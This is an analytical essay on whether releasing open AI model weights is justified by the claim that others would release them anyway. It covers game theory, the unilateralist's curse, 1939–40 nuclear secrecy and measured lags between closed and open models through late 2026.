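In the stag hunt, developers need discipline less than they need reassurance that the others will withhold their models. Each could promise to release its model only after another developer has released one.

Suppose a developer promises to publish only if another developer does. If nobody publishes, it gets 0. If somebody does, it follows, collects its gain of 2 and ends up with −8, the same as if it had published at once. So waiting is never worse than going first, and it is much better if everyone waits. A developer that insists on going first must expect to gain something from being first, and the inevitability argument doesn't justify that gain.

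Going first usually brings some advantage. If a follower gains only 1, a developer that waits loses a little whenever a rival publishes, and going first is the better choice once P is above 8/9, or about 89%. With nine rivals, P reaches that level when each has a 21.7% chance of releasing, up from 16.4% when followers gain nothing. The promise therefore makes holding more stable but doesn't guarantee it.

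It also has a practical weakness, because someone has to decide when a rival's model is comparable enough to release the others from their promises. A lab that wants to publish will be tempted to find that the condition has been met. Several labs' safety frameworks already contain clauses of this kind. And if one company releases its model, the other nine would, under the promises, release theirs too. In the game, those further releases do no more harm, but real models differ, and nine more would give attackers more to choose from.

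### What outsiders can check

If a developer breaks a promise to withhold weights, everyone can see it within hours because an open release is public. By then it is too late, so useful checks have to come earlier, while the developer is testing the model or preparing to publish it. China's registration system could in principle provide a record of these earlier steps, though so far the information goes to Beijing and not to foreign rivals.

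Both sides would also have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish. The CNAS article warns that without reliable tests some of these judgements will be wrong, and that a dangerous open model wrongly judged safe will spread everywhere. Washington and Beijing might work on shared tests through the dialogue and incident channel they set up in September 2026. An agreement between the two governments would do more than a promise from any one lab, because Beijing can bind several of the most active publishers at once.

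### The White House Accord and OpenAI's limits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might well object to a reckless open release by Meta or Nvidia. But hiring an auditor does not commit a company to withholding weights, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

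Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later went further, proposing that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). As a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Leahy had used to compare his copy of GPT-2 with the original.

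The limits would apply to a model's ability, not to who holds its weights, so a lab could respect them and still publish the weights. The limits could delay dangerous open releases only if the companies that make open models joined. One advantage of perplexity for open models is that anyone with the weights can measure it without relying on the developer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He still offered to collaborate.

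Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of development. The suit doesn't concern open weights, but a pact among closed labs to keep free rivals off the market could look even more suspicious, since the labs would profit from it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one.

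A government rule would avoid that problem, but the United States has none for published weights. Its one attempt at a general rule on weights, in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. China's draft covers open releases, but for now it would allow most of them.

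## What does the unilateralist's curse add?

The ten developers in the release game all knew that their model was harmful, and were unsure only about what the others would do. Real developers also have to guess how harmful a model is, and some will guess too low. Since any of them can release it without asking the others, the most optimistic one decides for everyone whether it is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

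The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. The curse describes open-weight releases well. The Centre for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe* points out that each developer relies on its own judgement about a release, with no shared standards.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

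Suppose a release has a true value V* for the common good, which nobody knows. Each of N developers forms an estimate, which is V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, the chance P that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x.

Let V* be −1, and let the errors be independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer then publishes only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With more developers, a mistake soon becomes likely:

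| Number of developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is greedy, and the errors don't lean towards optimism. But the model's release depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as more developers make one, even though the average gets more accurate.

Developers can offset the curse by requiring a higher estimate before they release. To bring the chance of a bad release by any of five developers back down to the 16% for a single developer, each must release only if its estimate is above about 0.83. This threshold would rarely block a good release with a V* of +1, since there would still be a 98.5% chance that at least one of the five would publish.

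The curse can also work in reverse. If all five had to agree before any could publish, the most pessimistic one would decide, and would block that good release 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A pact that let every lab veto every other lab's releases would have the same problem.

### A better prediction and a weaker excuse

The unilateralist's curse supports the first step of the inevitability argument. If ten developers could each publish a harmful model, at least one of them probably would, even if most were careful.

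But the curse also undermines the conclusion, because the developer that wants to publish may be the one that has misjudged. Suppose the true values of such releases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one developer's tests put its own model at +1. If the test error also has a standard deviation of 1, the developer's best guess should be +0.5, halfway between zero and its test result. It then learns that four other labs ran their own tests and each got a result below zero. Its best guess should now fall to about −0.54, so it should not release the weights.

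A developer usually won't know what the others found. Bostrom and colleagues argue that it should reason as if the others had all decided against publishing, because if anyone else publishes, the model is out whatever it decides. Careful bidders at auctions do the same, and offer what the item would be worth if they turned out to be the highest bidder. On the assumptions just described, each of two developers should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four developers, the threshold rises to about 1.

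This affects the earlier calculation of expected harm, in which nearly 60% of the harm came from the one-in-five chance that nobody else would publish within three years. If capable rivals hold back for that long, one likely reason is that they think the model is dangerous, so the harm per month is probably higher in that case than in the others. If it is 50% higher, the total rises from 12.3 months' worth of harm to 15.9.

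### When someone else is sure to publish

If a developer is certain that a rival will make the mistake of releasing a harmful model, the curse gives the developer no reason to hold back, since its own choice no longer decides whether the model is released. But, as the earlier calculation showed, certainty about the rival doesn't turn a harmful release into a good one.

Developers are also rarely that certain before the rival has acted, and the curse affects forecasts too. If several developers each guess when a rival will publish, the one with the earliest guess has the best excuse for releasing first, and its guess is the most likely to be too early.

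Going first can also seem like a way to prevent disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If each thinks its own safeguards are better than its rival's, the player who fears disaster most has the strongest incentive to hurry, even if its own safety work is inadequate. The paper treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, though in the original model of the curse the least worried actor moves first. The reasoning applies poorly to open weights because publishing a safer model doesn't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous one, whereas the winner of a winner-takes-all race can shut out its rival.

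### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, someone who wants to serve the common good and could act alone should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. They suggest three ways to do this.

The first is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides, as Leahy did when he talked to OpenAI about his copy of GPT-2. This doesn't always work, because the people who could act may not know about each other, they may still disagree after a long discussion, and sometimes the information they would have to share is itself dangerous. AI labs have an advantage here because they can compare test results without sharing the weights.

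The second is to adjust one's own estimate, as in the calculations above. This requires no communication, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do it well, since they rarely have precise numbers and known error rates for real decisions.

The third is to defer to the group in action while continuing to disagree in private. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest person decide, because the number of people then no longer matters. A majority vote is better, and people who can't communicate could each imagine how a vote would go. They could also follow existing laws and customs, though national laws may just recreate the problem among countries, with the most permissive one deciding.

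These rules perform very differently in the example with five developers:

| Rule | Harmful release (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good release (V* = +1) goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each demands an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 98.5% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

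A vote raises the question of who should take part. Counting only those who can act leaves out anyone who never developed the technology because they thought it was a bad idea, such as a lab that chose not to train a dangerous AI model. It also leaves out the people the decision will affect. Bostrom and colleagues wonder whether someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result should get a vote.

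### Shared mistakes and different motives

Like those for the release game, these figures assume that developers are independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five would publish the harmful model would fall from 58% to 41%. If they all made the same error, the chance would be 16%, as with a single developer. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged that real actors share information and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex.

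Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also make the remedies less useful. If five developers all make the same mistake, they will vote for it unanimously. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. Anyone who disagrees with the guru looks like a lone dissenter, even if everyone who thinks independently shares their view. The reader advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For AI labs, that would mean testing a model separately before comparing results.

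The model assumes that all developers care about the common good, but a company that expects to profit from a release has a second reason to publish. Suppose expected profit adds 0.5 to each developer's estimate of the release's value. Each developer then publishes the harmful AI model 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 58% to 84%. A vote among the companies would also be less reliable, because they would all share this bias.

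Companies may also keep a model closed to protect their profits. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and would lose customers if they gave the weights away, so their decision not to do so isn't much evidence that they think it would be dangerous. This weakens the claim that a lone publisher has probably misjudged. Differences in values also weaken it, because someone who cares more than others do about user freedom may want to publish even if everyone agrees on the risks.

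A norm of deferring to other labs could protect bad behaviour. The 2013 draft gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where the public is better off if one boss defies the others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. It recommends that open-source communities, outside experts and civil society help write release standards, and that governments enforce them when the stakes are high enough. These measures would reduce the power of any one developer without leaving the decision to its competitors.

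### Is conformity any better?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done harm in the past, because much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. The LessWrong post adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It argues that people already face more than enough pressure to conform, and that an extra principle of conformity would be "just one more source of drag on progress".

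Bostrom and colleagues reply that people remember successful mavericks better than failures. One failure was Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse may have been useful when scholars were too deferential, but is no longer needed because modern science rewards originality. That is plausible but hard to test. According to the post, weapons technology is an exception where caution is sensible, but altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there.

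Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse matters less when institutions can catch individual mistakes, as they usually do. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because years of trials will follow. He worries more about rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and in 2016 he thought future AI would combine all three. Published model weights fit his concern because no later trials follow in which someone could stop the release.

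A consensus to keep something secret can also be mistaken. By the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether publishing was a mistake. The four governments would have voted for secrecy, but the magazine was challenging their power.

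### Szilard's request and Joliot's answer

In 1939, a few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. Scientists had just discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked his colleagues to stop publishing.

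In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He raised the possibility of secrecy and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the *Physical Review* delayed Columbia's papers at his request. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a Washington laboratory agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Under the plan, journals would record when each paper arrived so that its authors kept the credit.

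Joliot refused, replying in April that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported related work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless. On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

The French refused partly because Joliot believed in open science and wanted money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to raise if others got the credit. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees, or that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. Their reasoning was partly an inevitability argument, and its main premise was wrong. They assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, when only Columbia was doing a similar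 experiment, and Columbia was asking them to wait. After the French refused, Columbia published too.

Weart calls the result disastrous. After the April paper, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may also have encouraged Soviet research. This is good evidence that publication brought official programmes forward, but weaker evidence that silence would have prevented them, since German physicists already knew about fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves.

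The curse explains only part of this. Joliot wasn't unusually optimistic about the danger. Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb was unlikely for many years. None of them had seriously considered separating the rare form of uranium used in bombs, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium, the other possible material. A vote in January would probably have favoured publishing. By April most of the people Szilard's group had approached were willing to wait, partly because Germany had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.

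Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had also seen that a chain reaction might be possible, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that this set off Britain's bomb project, though according to Weart, the physicist George Thomson had already decided that spring to warn the British government. Rotblat later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

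### The graphite result

Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to.

Weart thought this might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading German physicists, blamed a faulty experiment by his colleague Walther Bothe.

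Park, Herzele and Koeth's *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) challenges this account. Both sides used incorrect figures for carbon, but the Americans could make very pure graphite from petroleum coke. German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. EPJ, the journal that published the study, calls the German decision "a rational response to material constraints" in its summary, *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*.

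If so, the secret probably mattered less than Weart supposed. The Germans could still have learned from Fermi's result that purer graphite was worth pursuing, but they would have had to find a way to make it. Secrecy also had a drawback for the Allies. The French physicists who fled to England preferred heavy water, and the British followed them in thinking that carbon was an unlikely choice, though Fermi's figure might have changed their minds.

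In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper in which Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. A few weeks later two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same route. They hadn't seen its connection to fission, so they didn't know there was a decision to make, and no amount of caution about bombs would have stopped them.

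The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that reviewed fission papers before journals printed them. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. When researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium that December, they submitted their results to the *Physical Review* but withheld the details until after the war, as a book review in *Inference* recounts.

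Breit had two advantages over Szilard. France was falling to the Germans, and physicists who would have opposed censorship six months earlier now accepted it. And nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*, so a few editors could hold them back. Nobody has similar control over open weights, because a developer can post them on its own website.

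## How long has it taken for others to match a model?

Other developers took six months to match GPT-2. Since then, they have taken between two months and more than two years to publish an open-weight model as good as a leading closed one. People often cite this delay, called the replication lag, as evidence that someone else would have released a model anyway. For a developer about to publish its own weights, the relevant measure is instead the replacement time, which is how long another developer takes after that release to publish an equally good open model. In most of the few recorded cases, replacement took two or three months.

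### Closed models and their first open matches

The GPT-3 figures in the table come from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies by Ben Cottier. For language models since GPT-4, the table follows Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares scores on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

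| Closed model | Open-weight match | Lag | What counts as a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | 23 months | Same design, test scores within 2% |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM (BigScience), July 2022 | About 25 months | Similar size and purpose, not a replica |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | General judgement of picture quality |
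| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024 | 16 months | Higher score on the Progress Index |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Equal score on the Progress Index |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), November 2026 | 148 days | Higher score on the Progress Index |

The figure for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, is the least certain because it isn't based on a test score. It also depends on the starting date. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept a waiting list until late September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download.

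The GPT-4 figure is probably too high. On the Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B was level with a closed model released 71 days earlier. That release date fits GPT-4o, which was better than the original GPT-4, so an open model weaker than Llama 3.1 405B may have passed the original GPT-4 some months before.

Of the open models for which Raschka gives a lag, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to pass Fable 5. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5 had reached the same score, and scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

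### Why GPT-3 took so long

In 2021, EleutherAI justified its own releases by citing OpenAI's estimate that its lead over replications was at most six months. That was about right for DeepMind, a very rich rival, which had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But anyone who wanted to download a comparable model had to wait nearly four times as long as OpenAI had estimated. Rethink Priorities counts nine GPT-3-like models that came before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely available.

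EleutherAI had also argued that almost anyone could build such a model if volunteers with donated computers could, but the volunteers didn't manage it in those two years. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, one by Meta and one by EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX project, and only Meta's had succeeded. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own.

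The main obstacles were getting computing power and finding people who knew how to use it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts. Meta spent about $6 million two years later and had 11 core staff, compared with OpenAI's 25. Newer chips were up to six times as efficient, and more of the know-how and software had become public. Data and ideas were much less of a problem, because most of the ideas were in published papers. Stable Diffusion had about a two-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, which may be why a start-up could help produce it so quickly.

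Meta also limited access to OPT-175B to researchers it approved, probably hundreds or thousands of them. Anyone could download BLOOM, but it's unclear whether it was as good as GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that, as of 15 November 2022, nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The lag was at least 29 months by that stricter standard.

### The 2026 figures

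Comparing models across several years is hard because old tests become too easy and testers replace them. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, its comparison page for open models, says the Progress Index uses item response theory. This method estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together, and exam boards use it to put candidates who sat different papers on one scale.

For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon Ergo 175.

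These lags measure how old a level of ability was when an open model reached it. To find how long a new closed model will stay ahead, one has to start from its release and look forward. Raschka's dates imply that open models took 95 days to reach GPT-5.5 and 64 days to reach Claude Fable 5.1, but 148 days to reach Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out 48 days after Fable 5 but fell short of it, and no open model matched it until November.

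An average of how long others took to match a model will also be too low, because it leaves out closed models that nobody has matched yet. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Epoch AI uses a similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from 2025, was three months and 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, describes the change as a slight widening of the gap.

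*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gets almost the same answer from different data. It uses the evaluation group METR's measurements of the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For closed models, that length has doubled every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as the best open ones can.

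AISI's July estimate of four to seven months for hacking comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The other is the simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such tests. A model might also have the hacking skills but stall there because it can't keep a long plan going.

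### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 on a general index. The same model was therefore 3.4, 4 or nearly 7 months behind, depending on the test. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail by about seven months at judging from photographs how far along someone is in assembling IKEA furniture.

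Whether open models lag at all depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered a leaderboard for web page code in first place, ahead of every closed model. On a test of expert office work, though, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, which means that a grader would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

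Developers also work hardest on the abilities that get the most attention. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the lag separately on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the others the lag grew moderately. The average lag across all 18 has stayed flat at just under five months, but an index weighted heavily toward coding will show open models catching up.

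This makes it hard to say even whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, but Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly overall. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it widens and narrows in cycles. A leading lab finds a better way to build models and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), with a different set of benchmarks for each. In each era, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. The cycles are plausible, but three eras are very few to base a trend on, and the choice of benchmarks was partly subjective. They also say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it had caught up on the benchmarks.

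The length of the gap also depends on the start and end dates chosen. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner, which would lengthen the gap from 23 months to 27. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. A company that only wants a cheap model might measure the gap to that date, which gives 52 days, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has to wait for the weights.

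A small error in a model's score can produce a large error in the estimate of how far behind it is. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If its true score were two points lower, it would be level with GPT-5 and more than eight months behind. An estimate for a single model probably has an error of a few months either way, as large as most of the differences between the published averages.

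### How soon another open model arrives

Amazon Ergo shows why a developer shouldn't use the replication lag to predict its replacement time. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed models when it came out, the longest of Raschka's five lags. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and scored higher, so on general ability Ergo had a substitute before Amazon released it. The replacement time was zero. (Some American customers may not accept a Chinese model as a substitute, but an attacker presumably would.)

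OPT-175B is a less extreme case. It came out 23 months after GPT-3, but a developer who expected the next open model to take as long would have been badly wrong. BLOOM came out in July 2022, only two months after OPT-175B, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026). It was similar in size and purpose, but that doesn't prove it was as good, so it may not count as a replacement. GLM-130B, released in August by Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai, has a better claim, because Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3. He reports that users needed approval to download it, but that was also true of OPT-175B. The replacement time was therefore two months on a loose standard and about three on a stricter one.

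Epoch AI's scores and release dates make it possible to work out some later cases:

| Open model | Equalled by another developer's open model | Measure | Replacement time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | GLM-130B, August 2022 | Cottier's judgement | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated), 28 May 2025 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba), 25 July 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 58 days |
| Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 129 days |
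| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 57 days |
| Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi), 21 September 2026 | Intelligence Index | 56 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | More than 29 days |

Most of these figures are best read as upper limits, since another open model could have reached the same score sooner. The 129 days for Qwen3-235B is especially doubtful. After 104 days, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within 0.2 points of it, a difference far too small for the index to detect.

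Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported on 23 July that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by the 27th. Raschka's 95 days fit that date exactly if he was counting from the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro then became the top open model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a separate score that changes as the company updates its tests. Xiaomi is better known for phones and electric cars, so a developer watching only the famous AI labs would have missed the company that replaced its model.

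These were all among the best open models, which take the longest to replace. For an average open model, a substitute usually exists already. The waits are short compared with the lags because several Chinese companies are at about the same level and each publishes a new model every few months. Publishing the first model may have helped the next developer, so the waits aren't yet estimates of what would have happened without the release.

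The unlikely long waits mattered more than the typical short one in the calculation of expected harm. The table is little help in estimating those long waits because it has five completed cases, and a model far more capable than other open models could take much longer to match than any of them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro after a month

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such a model. Moonshot announced it on 23 October, and Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored so well against the frontier. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro also overtook MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. TechNode's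 *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

No other open model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December. In late November, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a score of 46 and the next open model, Tencent's Hy4, a score of 35. (Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since October, which lowered Kimi's score and took MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 46 to 30.) Amazon then released Ergo, which scored 323 on the Progress Index, compared with Kimi's 337. Closed models had taken 84 days to go from 323 to 337, so Ergo was nearly three months behind Kimi by that measure. If Amazon or Tencent improved at the same pace, they would catch up around the end of February, though another company could do so first.

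Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the age of the model's score on 3 December, made up of 64 days at release plus the 29 days since. It will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mistakes it for the time Moonshot took to catch up.

General scores may be a poor guide to the danger from hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before publishing the weights, although Franzen lists software security among the model's strengths. If the reduction worked, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, may already be a better tool for attackers. The replacement time for hacking would then be zero, as it was for Ergo on general ability.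 Kimi K3.1 Pro would also be a poor excuse for another developer to publish a model with its hacking skills intact.

### Forecasts from the summer of 2026

On 22 June, Dborin plotted the lag on the Intelligence Index since the summer of 2024 and drew a straight line through it, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. He didn't really believe this projection. In the same post, he found that the lag across 18 benchmarks was flat, and he concluded that the answer depended on the choice of test.

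The extrapolation was wrong. On 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index, and it trailed the best closed models by at least 11 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes. The extrapolation had been closer to being right in late October, when only Opus 5.5 was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Dborin had used. Then Moonshot took 12 days to publish the weights, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The lag can reach zero only if an open model matches the best closed model of that day, and the closed labs keep releasing better ones.

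Projecting Mozilla's figures forward would be the same mistake as trusting Dborin's line. If the tasks that open models can handle keep doubling in length every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months, open models will catch up about 11 months after September 2026.

Forecasts about hacking are harder to score. On 4 June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a warning that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said open models might be only five to seven months behind. If that gap is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, open models would catch up between early September and early November.

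Whether an open model had matched Mythos Preview by the autumn depends on the test. In June, security researchers already thought GLM-5.2 was roughly in Mythos Preview's range at finding flaws, which would make Strait's forecast too cautious. Nathan Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level overall. But Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of hacking ability. If that lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. On that evidence, Strait was right about the size of the lag, but open models hadn't clearly matched Mythos Preview by the autumn.

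In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate of four to seven months was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's results soon supported this caution. It matched GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index, but in NIST's July tests it got much less far through the simulated network attack than the best American models.

Scott Alexander expected closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones. That has been fairly accurate for hacking, but the gap in general ability was about half that in early December. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which was still too early to judge.

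## Can those timelines show what would have happened otherwise?

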